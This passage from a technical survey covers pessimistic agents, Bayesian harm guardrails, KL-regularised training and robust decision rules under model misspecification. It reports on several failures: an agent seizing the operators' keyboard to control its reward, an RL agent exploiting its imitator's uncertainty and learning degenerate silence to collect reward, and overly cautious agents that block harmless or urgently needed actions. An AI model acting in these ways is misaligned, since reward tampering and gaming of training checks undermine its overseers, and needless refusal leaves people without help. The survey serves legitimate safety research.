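so any shortfall shrinks to nothing as time passes. The probability of asking the mentor also goes to zero. The theorem assumes that the true environment is among the agent's world-models and that the mentor's policy is among its models of the mentor. The rewards the agent actually receives must also stay above some fixed positive number.

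Realizability keeps the probability of the true model from falling to zero. Every other model must then either lose its probability or come to predict correctly what happens under the agent's own policy. Suppose the mentor's prospects remained better than the agent's by some fixed amount. The agent would keep drawing the true world-model and the true mentor policy, and would keep handing over control. It would learn what the mentor's policy achieves over longer and longer periods, until copying the mentor was better under every model it kept. Because the agent always chooses the plan with the best worst case, it could not go on preferring its own plan.

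The theorem does not limit how long this takes. It also compares the two policies from the agent's current position, so an agent already in a trap can satisfy it.

The agent can do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. For any β, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

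### Events that have never happened

The second theorem concerns any event E that a program can recognise from the history of actions and observations. It states that

P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the prior probability of the true environment. The number c compares the true environment with a doomsday version of it, which behaves identically until E happens and then gives no reward ever again. It is the doomsday version's prior probability divided by w.

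As long as E has not happened, the two versions predict the same observations, so the doomsday version has c times the probability of the truth. If its probability is more than 1 − β, the other models' probabilities cannot add up to more than β, so the agent must keep it. Any plan that begins by causing E then has a worst case of 0, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

The remaining danger is that misleading observations could reduce the truth's probability so much that the agent drops the doomsday version. The chance that the truth's probability ever falls to 1/k of its prior value is at most 1/k, and setting k = c · w / (1 − β) gives the theorem. This proof also needs realizability, because the doomsday version is a modified copy of the true environment. Cohen and Hutter ensure that this copy is on the agent's list by assuming that the list contains every environment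 a program can simulate within certain time and memory limits, and that checking for E fits within similar limits.

The designers need only an upper limit on how hard the bad event is to recognise, and a mentor who will not cause it. They don't have to describe the event to the agent. Cohen's example of such an event is that everyone is probably about to be dead.

However, the theorem covers only the final step towards E. In the coin example, let E be the moment when an observer becomes 99% sure that the choices favour heads. Cohen and Hutter show that E is certain to happen. With a high enough β, the choice that convinces the observer will probably come from the mentor's coin flip, not from the agent, but only after the agent has brought the observer close to 99%. The theorem also applies to the event "the agent takes an action that will probably lead to E", but this may be much harder to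 recognise than E itself.

### How much pessimism safety requires

Suppose the true environment has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and the doomsday version takes ten more bits to describe, which makes c about 1 in 1,000. To keep the agent's chance of causing E below 1%, 1 − β must be no more than about 1 in 100 million. If the agent first watches the mentor long enough to become almost sure of the true environment, 1 − β can be as high as about 1 in 100,000.

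At such levels, the agent also avoids harmless novelties, because the proof does not depend on whether E is good or bad. If the first cure for a disease is as easy to recognise as a catastrophe, the agent will probably leave it to the mentor.

In a forum post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen, writing as michaelcohen (2020), was unsure how useful the agent would be at a β that made it safe. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and it might never do much better than a human. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that it might always defer to the mentor, which would make it useless. The first theorem rules this out for every β below 1, but an agent that eventually stops deferring could still take too long to be useful.

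Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a pessimistic agent could still outperform people. A 99% pessimistic agent should be able to exploit any pattern that is at least 99% likely to be real, and people miss many such patterns. The argument is plausible, but it uses a β of 0.99, far below the value the safety theorem requires in the example above.

A lower β may be enough to prevent some specific failures. Suppose an agent is unsure whether its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are or on which keys they press to record their satisfaction. A reward-maximising agent that considers the second hypothesis likely enough would seize the keyboard if it could. A pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses expects little reward from seizing it, because the operators would be unhappy. If the first hypothesis has a probability of 20%, any β above 0.8 ensures that the agent keeps it. Cohen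 expects preventing such failures to require much less pessimism than the theorem does. Unlike the theorem, this argument assumes the agent has a reasonable model of what its operators want.

### A cautious but plausible hypothesis

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use a similar idea to build a guardrail, a separate check that blocks an agent's action if the risk of harm is too high. The true risk is unknown, so they look for an upper bound on it.

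When the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the guardrail chooses the hypothesis h with the highest value of

P(h) · (probability of harm under h),

where P(h) is its posterior probability. With enough data, the true hypothesis t becomes the most probable one. From then on,

P(t) · harm(h) ≥ P(h) · harm(h) ≥ P(t) · harm(t),

so the harm predicted by the chosen hypothesis is at least the true risk. In the example with four models, suppose the new action causes harm with probability 1% under A, B and C, and with certainty under D. The average risk is about 5%, so a guardrail that used the average and a limit of 10% would allow the action. The products are 0.006 for A, smaller for B and C, and 0.04 for D. The cautious guardrail therefore chooses D, estimates the risk at 100% and blocks the action.

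For observations that depend on one another, Bengio and colleagues use a set of hypotheses. A hypothesis belongs to the set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the more probable ones. The highest risk predicted by any member of the set is an upper bound on the true risk at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

α < δ · (prior probability of the true hypothesis).

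In the example, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.03 includes D and raises the bound from 1% to 100%. If the truth has a prior probability of 1% and the designers want 95% confidence, α must be below 0.0005.

The bound can fail if the truth is not among the hypotheses. Suppose harm occurs whenever a fair coin lands heads, but the only hypotheses are that the chance of heads is 40% or 60%. Bengio and colleagues show that the posterior then keeps swinging between near certainty in one hypothesis and in the other. Whenever only the 40% hypothesis is in the set, the guardrail underestimates the risk.

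Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on an "exploding bandit" with ten levers. The agent seeks high rewards, but a reward above a certain threshold makes the machine explode and ends the episode. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls, a guardrail with α near 0 blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the cautious guardrail performed much like one that used the Bayesian average risk. They list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple hypotheses that treat harmless actions as harmful can fit any amount of data.

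### Why staying close to an imitator is not enough

Another way to keep an agent to familiar behaviour is to penalise it for departing from a model of how people behave. Developers do this when they train language models with rewards. They start with a base model that predicts human text and limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(agent, base model), which is large when the agent often does what the base model would rarely do.

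*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail when the base model is a Bayesian imitator. Suppose a person would never press a certain button, but the imitator has too little data to be sure and assigns a 1% probability to pressing it. An agent that presses the button 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

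Their main theorem concerns an imitator with Solomonoff's prior, which gives shorter programs more weight. For every program that describes how a person acts, a somewhat longer one describes somebody who acts identically until a certain unprecedented event and from then on maximises the agent's reward. If the extra instructions take n bits, the longer program has at least 2⁻ⁿ times the weight of the shorter one, and no data from before the event can change this ratio. The agent can therefore wait for the event and then pursue nearly the highest possible reward for the rest of its life, while diverging from the imitator by at most n bits in total. With n = 20, the agent can do this even though the imitator gives such behaviour a probability of only about one in a million.

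Cohen and Hutter's safety proof uses almost the same construction, a model in which everything changes after a new event. In their proof, such a model makes the pessimistic agent avoid that event, whereas here it allows a reward-maximising agent to change its behaviour.

More training data helps very little. As more simple events occur, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet takes longer to describe, but the length of its shortest description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, "step number one trillion" is a very short description of an event far in the future.

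To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral was the base model and also wrote the student's replies. Another model scored the positivity of each of these replies from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the agent could diverge from Mixtral by a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

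With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which counted as neutral and scored 0.5, and short turns left room for more turns. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. Once the conversation was mostly silent, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used little more of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, preferred the untrained base model to the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 85%.

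A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the base model does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 contains a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's imitation of it. The experiment used one task and one base model, so it does not show how common the problem is. It also did not test the claim, which the theorem relies on, that reward-maximising behaviour is usually simple.

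As a remedy, they propose the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It assigns each action the lowest probability given by any plausible model of the demonstrator, and asks for help with the remaining probability. For example, if one model gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the imitator uses 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and asks for help 40% of the time. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overestimates the probability of an action. An agent that stays close to the imitator therefore stays at least as close to the demonstrator, and cannot do anything the demonstrator would never do.

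In a simulated travel agency with three demanding clients, this imitator chose among about half a million models of the demonstrator. It asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, about 4% of the occasions when a client needed a recommendation, and no client left. But exact calculation is infeasible for rich sets of models, and Cohen and colleagues say nobody knows how to approximate it well for a language model.

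### Does too much pessimism fail gracefully?

In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen describes a more practical design. An adversary builds a world-model that gives the agent as little reward as possible while fitting past data almost as well as the best model does, and the agent trains inside it. Methods for learning from stored data use a related kind of pessimism. Cohen accepts that the agent cannot act if the adversary finds a plausible way for every action to end badly, but calls this a graceful failure rather than a catastrophic one.

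This description is reasonable if inaction is harmless. In the exploding bandit, the episode ends when the guardrail rejects every lever, so the agent loses only the reward it might have earned. Many office tasks are similar, since a person can do whatever the agent declines to do.

That description is poor if delay does serious harm. Suppose a storm is damaging a power grid. Waiting will keep 5% of homes supplied under every model. An untried switching plan will keep 90% supplied under models with a combined probability of 96%, and none under the remaining model. With β = 0.97, the agent prefers to wait, although the plan would supply 86% of homes on average. A reader of the forum version of *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* observed that such an agent "cannot be roused to (extreme) action by extreme circumstance".

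A mentor can prevent this failure by answering quickly. If the agent expects the mentor to use the plan, and the random amount in its rule for asking is again between 0 and 2, it has about a 41% chance of asking at each step. If each step lasts a minute, help arrives within a few minutes. If the mentor is asleep, or understands the grid no better than the agent does, most homes lose power. Cohen's claim therefore depends on what happens while the agent waits, which the agent's degree of pessimism does not determine.

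A graceful failure in Cohen's sense also does not imply graceful degradation, in which losses grow in proportion to the error in the agent's model. A tiny increase in the probability of one bad model can push that probability over the threshold and make the agent abandon a valuable action altogether.

Cohen suggests limiting pessimism to particular questions. An agent trained on examples of truths and lies could assume the worst about whether it is lying, but use ordinary probabilities for far-fetched questions, such as whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. This would make the agent more useful, but its designers would have to know in advance which questions call for pessimism, whereas the original theorem covers dangers that nobody has thought of.

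### Avoiding traps and coping with false models

When Kosoy and Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, Cohen remarked in an online discussion that they seemed to be thinking along similar lines. Kosoy replied that the two theories have different aims. Cohen and Hutter assume realizability and use pessimism to avoid traps, while infra-Bayesianism drops that assumption and does not address traps. Cohen agreed that the results are very different, but pointed out that the two agents choose actions similarly. Kosoy thought there might be a way to merge the theories, since both use the maximin rule.

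The difference is clear in the earlier example, where 6% of rounds are bad but the agent's only hypotheses are 4% and 10%. After 10,000 typical rounds, the evidence overwhelmingly favours 4%, a rate at which the risky action would be worth taking. Cohen and Hutter's agent is pessimistic only while it is uncertain, so even with a β of 0.999999 it keeps only the false 4% hypothesis and takes the risk every round. It almost never consults a mentor who plays safe, because the mentor earns less under that hypothesis.

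## Proofs about agents whose caution depends on how well their models fit

After 10,000 rounds, Cohen and Hutter's agent still relies on its false 4% hypothesis, although it has enough data to show that neither of its hypotheses fits. An agent that measured this misfit could become more cautious as the misfit grew. Economists have designed such an agent with tools from control engineering. Researchers in that field found in the 1970s that the best controller for a model can fail when the model is very slightly wrong.

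### An optimal controller with no margin for error

A controller keeps a system such as an aircraft close to a target by choosing a control signal at every moment. In the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) problem, linear equations describe the system, the noise follows a bell curve, and the penalty depends on the squares of the deviation and of the control signal. The optimal controller combines a Kalman filter, which uses the model to estimate the system's state from noisy measurements, with a feedback rule, which sets the control signal as if that estimate were exact.

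Engineers already knew that the feedback rule tolerates large errors in the strength of the control when the controller can observe the state exactly. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, settled an open question by showing that no such guarantee holds when the controller has to rely on the filter.

Doyle's example has two state variables:

rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

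rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + m · u + w

Here w is random noise, u is the control signal, and m is the strength of the control, which the controller's model takes to be exactly 1. The controller sees only a noisy measurement of x₁, and the cost is q · (x₁ + x₂)² + u². A blog post, *no gain margins lqg* (2017), works through the algebra. If s is the variance of w, the filter and the feedback rule have gains, or strengths of response, of

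d = 2 + √(4 + s) and f = 2 + √(4 + q),

and the system can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m) · d · f > 0.

It therefore becomes unstable once m exceeds 1 + 1/(df). With q = s = 60, both gains are 10, and the system becomes unstable if the control is more than 1% stronger than in the model. With gains of 10,000, an excess of one part in a million is enough. The state then moves away from the target, and the cost grows without limit. If the controller could observe both variables exactly, the same feedback rule with f = 10 would be stable for any m of 0.4 or more.

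Every LQG controller has some margin for error, but Doyle showed that no single margin, however small, holds for all of them. The margin shrinks as the designer penalises deviations more heavily relative to control effort, or as the noise in the system increases. Doyle concluded that engineers must test the margin of each design.

### An adversary that pays for each distortion

From the mid-1970s, control theorists began to design controllers for the worst case within a set of models close to their best one. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, adapted this approach for economics. Their agent has a model q that it regards as an approximation. An imagined adversary can replace q with any other distribution p, but pays a price proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p, q), also known as relative entropy. The agent values an action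 with payoff u at

min [ E_p(u) + D(p, q)/λ ], taken over every distribution p,

where E_p(u) is the expected payoff under p. The number λ sets the agent's caution, because a larger λ makes distortions cheaper.

The minimum has a simple formula. Let Z be the average of exp(−λu) under q, and let q* be the distribution that gives each outcome the probability q · exp(−λu)/Z. Writing out the divergence from q* shows that, for any p,

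E_p(u) + D(p, q)/λ = D(p, q*)/λ − (1/λ) · log Z.

Only the first term on the right depends on p. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same, so the adversary chooses q*. The value of the action is then

−(1/λ) · log E_q[exp(−λu)].

When λ is close to zero, this is approximately the expected payoff minus λ/2 times the payoff's variance, so the agent behaves almost like a Bayesian. When λ is very large, the worst outcome dominates the average, and the value approaches the lowest payoff possible under q.

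In the example of a safe action worth 0.5 and a risky one worth 1 in a good world and −10 in a bad one, suppose the agent's model assigns the bad world a probability of 1%.

| λ | Adversary's probability of the bad world | Value of the risky action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.89 | risky |
| 0.1 | 2.9% | 0.80 | risky |
| 0.2 | 8.4% | 0.61 | risky |
| 0.25 | 13.6% | 0.45 | safe |
| 0.5 | 71% | −1.47 | safe |
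| 1 | 99.8% | −5.40 | safe |

The values include the adversary's penalty for distorting the probabilities, so they are higher than the expected payoffs under the distorted probabilities. The safe action has a value of 0.5 at every λ, because no distortion can change a constant payoff. The agent switches to the safe action near λ = 0.24.

An agent that can divide its stake between the two actions can switch gradually. The best share for the risky action is 100% until λ reaches about 0.14, and 0.14/λ after that, which is 56% at λ = 0.25 and 28% at λ = 0.5. A maximin agent with a fixed ceiling on the chance of a bad world instead puts its whole stake on one action or the other.

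The criterion also gives a guarantee, as Hansen and Sargent point out. Since the value is a minimum over all distributions, it follows that if the true distribution is p, then

expected payoff ≥ value − D(p, q)/λ.

If error is measured by divergence, the guaranteed payoff falls in proportion to the model's error, as graceful degradation requires. At λ = 0.2, the agent takes the risk. If the true chance of the bad world is 6%, the divergence is 0.059, the guarantee is 0.32 and the actual average is 0.34. If the true chance is 50%, the guarantee is −7.5 and the actual average is −4.5. Raising λ makes the guarantee fall more slowly as the error grows, but also lowers its starting value. If something happens that was impossible under q, the divergence is infinite and there is no guarantee.

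Hansen and Sargent compared three interest-rate rules in economist Laurence Ball's small model of inflation and output. The two robust rules did worse than the ordinary optimal rule when the model was correct, but better when an adversary distorted it enough. The distortions came from the theory itself, so the comparison illustrates the trade-off but doesn't show how often a real central bank would gain from using a robust rule.

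### Letting the evidence set the level of caution

Someone has to choose λ in advance, and Hansen and Sargent suggest basing the choice on how hard it would be to tell the distorted model from the original with the available data. But with a fixed λ, the agent stays cautious even if its model turns out to be exactly right. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) makes λ depend on how well the agent's models have fitted so far.

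Lanzani's agent has a set of models and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It calculates the robust value of each action under each model, and averages these values using the updated probabilities. This way of making a single choice comes from Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, who treat every model as a simplification. After t rounds, the agent sets

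λ = (1/(c · t)) · log( L_alternatives / L_models ),

where L_models is the highest probability that any of its own models gave to the data, L_alternatives is the highest that any model in a much broader set gave to them, and c is a positive constant. A smaller c makes the agent more cautious for the same misfit.

If there are finitely many possible outcomes, the broader set can contain every distribution, and the observed frequencies fit best. When the outcomes do not depend on the agent's actions, λ is therefore the divergence of the observed frequencies from the closest model, divided by c. The agent uses the broader set only to measure fit, not to plan.

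This solves the problem of the agent whose only hypotheses are 4% and 10%. When 6% of rounds are bad, the agent becomes almost certain of the 4% hypothesis, as Berk's theorem predicts, but the remaining divergence of 0.0045 keeps λ near 0.0045/c. Under the 4% hypothesis, the risky action is worth less than 0.5 once λ exceeds about 0.024, so an agent with c below about 0.19 eventually chooses the safe action. If 4% of rounds are bad, λ falls to zero, and the same agent takes the risky action and earns 0.56 on average.

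### Two requirements and one rule

Lanzani judges rules for setting λ by two requirements. The first is *safety*. Whatever the true process, the agent's long-run average payoff must be at least what its safest action guarantees against every outcome, minus a small allowance ε. A Bayesian can fail this. Suppose an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or sit out, winning or losing 1 point per bet. It thinks the chance of heads is either 90% or 40%, but the true chance is 60%. The 40% hypothesis is closer to the truth, with a divergence of 0.081 compared with 0.311 for the 90% hypothesis, so the Bayesian eventually bets on tails every time. It loses an average of 0.2 points a round, when sitting out would have lost nothing.

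The other requirement is that if one of the agent's models is close enough to the truth for every action, the agent's average payoff falls no more than ε below what a Bayesian with accurate models might get. That benchmark may be low, because even such a Bayesian can do badly, for instance by never trying a slot machine that it wrongly expects to pay poorly.

Lanzani proves that for every decision problem of this kind and every ε, some value of c makes the rule meet both requirements. The proof of safety assumes, for contradiction, that in more than a small share of rounds the agent keeps playing some action that earns less than the safe guarantee. If its models predict that action's results badly, the misfit keeps λ above a certain level, and a small enough c makes this level so high that the agent rejects the action. If its models predict the results well, the agent knows the action is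 worse than the safe one and rejects it at any λ. Both cases contradict the assumption that the agent keeps playing the action. The rule meets the other requirement because a small enough misfit keeps λ close to zero, where the agent chooses almost as a Bayesian would.

In the coin example, λ approaches 0.081/c. Under the 40% hypothesis, betting on tails is worth more than sitting out only if λ is below log 1.5, or about 0.405. An agent with c below 0.2 therefore sits out, and no longer loses 0.2 points a round.

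Lanzani uses the same coin to show that more lenient or more demanding rules can fail. Under an increasingly lenient rule, λ becomes negligible compared with the average log-likelihood ratio (the log in the formula above, divided by t). When 60% of flips are heads, λ goes to zero and the agent bets on tails like the Bayesian. Under an increasingly demanding rule, λ becomes vastly larger than that average. If 91% of flips are heads, the 90% hypothesis is nearly right and betting on heads would gain 0.82 points a round, but this small misfit still eventually drives λ to infinity, and the agent sits out. The theorem excludes only rules that differ from Lanzani's by an ever-growing factor, so it leaves more than one possible formula.

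The constant c depends on the problem, and Lanzani does not claim that one value works everywhere. If each bet were for 0.1 points instead of 1, the agent would sit out only with c below 0.02. But an agent with a very low c can miss good bets. With 1-point bets and c = 0.01, it sits out when the coin lands heads 45% of the time, although betting on tails would gain an average of 0.1 points a round. Designers therefore need to know the stakes in advance and decide how much model error the agent should tolerate. Even then, the safety guarantee is only as good as what the safest action guarantees, which is little if every action can end in disaster.

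### Where the agent ends up

Another of Lanzani's theorems describes agents that settle on one action for good, when none of their models is exactly right about its results. An agent with an increasingly lenient rule settles on an action that is best for a Bayesian who trusts the closest models. An agent with an increasingly demanding rule settles on the action with the best worst case, where the adversary can choose any outcome that is possible under the models. With Lanzani's own rule, the agent settles on an action with the highest robust value under the closest models, where

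λ = (divergence of the truth from the closest model, for the action it plays) / c.

The same design can thus produce the Bayesian, the maximin agent or Hansen and Sargent's robust agent, depending on how the agent reacts to a poor fit. Under Lanzani's rule, λ goes to zero if the agent's models are exactly right about the action it settles on.

Lanzani links demanding rules to the law of small numbers, a common fallacy in which people expect even a short run of data to match the true frequencies. An agent that divides the log-likelihood ratio by √t instead of t behaves this way. With c = 1 and 60% of flips landing heads, its λ is about 0.8 after 100 flips and 8 after 10,000. The theory predicts that such people become more averse to uncertainty when their models are wrong. It also predicts that two people with the same models can end up with different levels of caution if early luck leads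 one to settle on an action that the models explain well and the other on an action that they explain badly.

### A taxpayer who works too hard

Lanzani illustrates the rule with a taxpayer who can earn an income of 1 or 2. Earning 2 takes extra effort, which the taxpayer values at 0.4. The average tax rate is 25% on an income of 1 and 50% on an income of 2, plus random noise with a variance of 1. The taxpayer wrongly believes the same average rate applies to any income and the noise has a variance of 2. The noise is unrealistically large, but this keeps the arithmetic simple.

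Low effort has a true expected payoff of 0.75, and high effort only 2 · 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6. A taxpayer who works hard pays an average tax rate of 50%, assumes the same rate would apply to the lower income, and so values low effort at 0.5. A Bayesian with this belief keeps working too hard.

For payoffs that follow a bell curve, the robust value is exactly the mean minus λ/2 times the variance. A higher income multiplies the noise in the tax rate, so the taxpayer thinks the payoff has a variance of 2 with low effort and 8 with high effort. The robust values are therefore

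high effort: 0.6 − 4λ

low effort: 0.5 − λ.

The divergence between the true and the assumed distribution is log √2 + 1/4 − 1/2, or about 0.097, so λ is about 0.097/c. High effort stops being stable when λ exceeds 1/30, which happens when c is below about 2.9.

A footnote in Lanzani's preprint sets c to 10 and gives the values of low and high effort as −0.5 and −1.4. The formulas instead give λ as about 0.01 and the two values as 0.49 and 0.56, so the taxpayer keeps working too hard. The example illustrates Lanzani's point when c is smaller.

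Even then, the taxpayer may not settle on low effort. After a spell of low effort, the taxpayer has seen a rate of 25% and assumes that it would also apply to the higher income. High effort now seems to be worth 1.1 − 4λ, compared with 0.75 − λ for low effort, so low effort is stable only if λ is at least 0.117, which requires c to be below about 0.83. When c is between 0.83 and 2.9, neither choice is stable, and the taxpayer keeps switching. With c = 2, the share of time spent on high effort, if it converges, converges to about 81%.

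At high effort, the taxpayer's model predicts the average tax bill correctly, so the taxpayer's caution comes only from assuming the wrong amount of noise. If the taxpayer had assumed the correct variance of 1, the model would fit perfectly, λ would be zero, and high effort would be stable for every c. The false belief about the tax schedule causes the bad decision, but it does not by itself make the taxpayer more cautious, because the taxpayer never sees the tax bill for the other income. In general, an agent's misfit reflects only errors about the actions it takes.

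Lanzani proves a more general version of the result. Suppose the average return on effort falls as effort rises, but the agent thinks it is constant. A Bayesian then exerts too much effort, and an agent with Lanzani's rule never settles on more effort than the Bayesian. The result also covers a firm that ignores the effect of its own output on the market price.

More caution can make an error worse. In another of Lanzani's examples, a buyer does not realise that sellers of better goods ask for higher prices. A Bayesian buyer bids too little, because it does not expect a higher bid to bring in better goods. Evidence of the link between price and quality makes the buyer's model fit worse, which raises λ and makes the buyer more cautious. Bidding nothing has a certain payoff, so the buyer becomes even less inclined to trade.

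### How the predictions compare with behaviour

To support the tax example, Lanzani cites a study by Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky. About 40% of the people they surveyed had beliefs that fitted the single-rate assumption, but 20% fewer acted on it. This is what one would expect if people did not fully trust their own models, but Lanzani notes that it is also consistent with everyone sharing the mistaken belief and responding to it weakly. The study did not test the theory or measure whether people became more cautious when their tax bills surprised them.

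An experiment by Ignacio Esponda and colleagues comes closer to testing the predicted link between poor fit and caution. One group of participants began with a wrong model because they neglected base rates, meaning how common something is before any specific evidence is considered. After 200 rounds, their average choice lay between the best choice under that model and the best choice if all outcomes were equally likely. Another group, who started without a firm model, made choices much closer to the ones that were actually best. Lanzani takes this as a sign that people with a wrong model rely on it less without giving it up, but knows of no experiment that tests the link directly.

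### Policies that never settle

An agent that follows Lanzani's rule can switch between actions forever, and Lanzani uses this to explain cycles in monetary policy. A central bank chooses between a conservative policy and an aggressive one that accepts more inflation to lower unemployment. The bank's models correctly describe the average effects of both policies but omit that the aggressive one also makes inflation more variable.

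Under the conservative policy, the bank's models fit well and λ falls, until the aggressive policy looks better. Once the bank adopts it, inflation varies more than the models predict, λ rises, and the bank returns to the conservative policy. Lanzani proves that if c is small enough, neither policy is stable. If the share of time spent on each policy converges, it converges to a value where the resulting λ leaves the bank indifferent between them. The more the bank can reduce unemployment through inflation, the more time it spends on the aggressive policy, at least in the highest and lowest of the possible solutions.

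Lanzani notes that this pattern matches the policy cycles that Thomas Sargent documented. This is weak evidence, since changes in governments, central bankers or economic theory could also produce cycles. Lanzani also argues that the bank would have little reason to break the cycle, because it cannot predict the switches exactly and comes to regard the two policies as almost equally good. But the bank judges the policies using a model that leaves out part of the risk.

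Fudenberg and Mudekereza (2026), in *Complexity and Misspecification*, regard such cycles as costly, because they undermine a central bank's credibility. Their example is a bank that alternates between fixing its exchange rate and letting it float. They propose to end the cycles by giving the agent a preference for simple worst cases. Its value for an action becomes

min [ E_p(u) + D(p, q)/λ + μ · H(p) ], taken over every distribution p,

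where H(p) = −Σ p · log p is the *entropy* of p, which is high when p spreads its probability over many outcomes. With a positive μ, the adversary has to pay more for such distributions, and prefers a simple story in which one particular thing goes wrong. The agent keeps μ proportional to λ, so both concerns fade if its models turn out to be right.

The change tends to favour safe actions. For a risky action, the adversary can put most of the probability on the bad outcome, so its distribution has low entropy. For an action with a constant payoff, it gains nothing by doing this, so its distribution may stay spread out, and the entropy term then raises the action's value. Fudenberg and Mudekereza prove that with one safe and one risky action, a strong enough preference for simplicity removes the cycles, and the agent ends up playing the safe action. The theorem assumes that λ stays within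 fixed limits whenever the agent keeps using the risky action. It also assumes that whenever the risky action looks at least as good as the safe one, the adversary's distribution for the safe action has more entropy than its distribution for the risky action, by at least a fixed amount.

The entropy assumption matters a great deal. In Fudenberg and Mudekereza's numerical example, λ is 1, and the risky action pays 1 with 70% probability and otherwise 0. The safe action pays 0.4 whether its outcome is good or bad, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Without the entropy term, the risky action is worth 0.58 and the safe one 0.40. Fudenberg and Mudekereza report that a large enough μ reverses the choice, but their formula gives 1.20 for the risky action and 1.09 for the safe one even when μ has its greatest effect. The choice would reverse if the safe action paid 0.55, since it would then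 be worth 1.24.

In both cases, the entropy term adds as much as 0.69 to the value of the safe action, only because of randomness that doesn't affect its payoff. If the irrelevant outcome were 99% certain, the term would add at most about 0.01, and the preference for simplicity would push the agent towards the risky action. The theorem therefore depends on how the designer describes outcomes that don't matter. Even where it applies, ending the cycles raises the agent's average payoff only if the safe action is better. If the risky action is better, an agent that always takes the safe one loses the gains it made in the periods when it took the risk.

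### A short-sighted agent in a fixed world

Lanzani's agent considers only the current round, so it never tries an action in order to learn from it. Lanzani explains that the most direct way to make the agent plan ahead would sometimes lead it to abandon its plans, as a maximin agent does when it updates each of its distributions separately.

The theorems also assume that each action has fixed chances of producing each outcome. If those chances change, the agent can be slow to notice, because it averages the misfit over all past rounds. Suppose its only model gives bad rounds a probability of 1%, c is 0.1, and exactly 1% of the first 10,000 rounds are bad. If the share then jumps to 50%, the agent keeps taking the risky action for about 600 more rounds, until λ reaches 0.24, and loses about 3,000 points compared with playing safe.

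Some patterns never affect λ because the agent compares its models only with alternatives in which the rounds are independent. If a coin alternates between heads and tails, half the flips are heads, so a fair-coin model seems to fit perfectly. λ then goes to zero, and the agent does not become more cautious.

The theory does not cover traps, because it assumes that no action can change what later actions do. In a world with traps, the rule could make the agent too bold. If its models have accurately predicted a million ordinary rounds, λ is close to zero, and the agent will judge an untried, possibly fatal action almost exactly as a Bayesian would. Cohen and Hutter's agent would probably defer to its mentor instead, if it were pessimistic enough and had the true model among its hypotheses.

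## Proven limits on combining performance, guarantees and graceful degradation

The constant c in Lanzani's rule trades safety against missed opportunities, but the theorem does not quantify this trade-off. Computer scientists have calculated it exactly for some simpler problems, in which an agent receives a forecast of unknown quality and must decide how much to trust it.

*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes three measures based on the ratio of the agent's loss to the loss of someone who knew the future. *Consistency* is the agent's highest possible ratio when the forecast is exactly right, and *robustness* is its highest possible ratio with any forecast. Lower is better for both. *Smoothness* describes how fast the upper limit on the ratio rises as the forecast error grows. The three measures correspond to performance when the model is right, the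 guarantee when it is wrong, and graceful degradation in between.

### Renting or buying skis

A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, but does not know how long the season will last. A skier who knew would buy on the first day of a season lasting at least 10 days, and otherwise rent. A skier who ignores the forecast does best to rent for nine days and buy on day 10. The worst case is a season of at least 10 days, when this skier pays 19 instead of 10, a ratio of 1.9.

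A skier who fully trusts the forecast buys on the first day if it predicts at least 10 days, and otherwise rents every day. This is optimal when the forecast is right. But if the forecast is 9 days and the season lasts 100, the skier pays 100 instead of 10, and the ratio of these two amounts grows without limit as the season gets longer.

*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, revised from a 2018 conference paper) proposes a compromise with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. The skier buys on day 10λ if the forecast is at least 10 days and on day 10/λ otherwise, both rounded up.

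| Rule | Buys after a long forecast | Buys after a short forecast | Worst ratio, right forecast | Worst ratio, any forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the forecast | day 10 | day 10 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| λ = 0.5 | day 5 | day 20 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| λ = 0.2 | day 2 | day 50 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| Trust it fully | day 1 | never | 1 | no limit |

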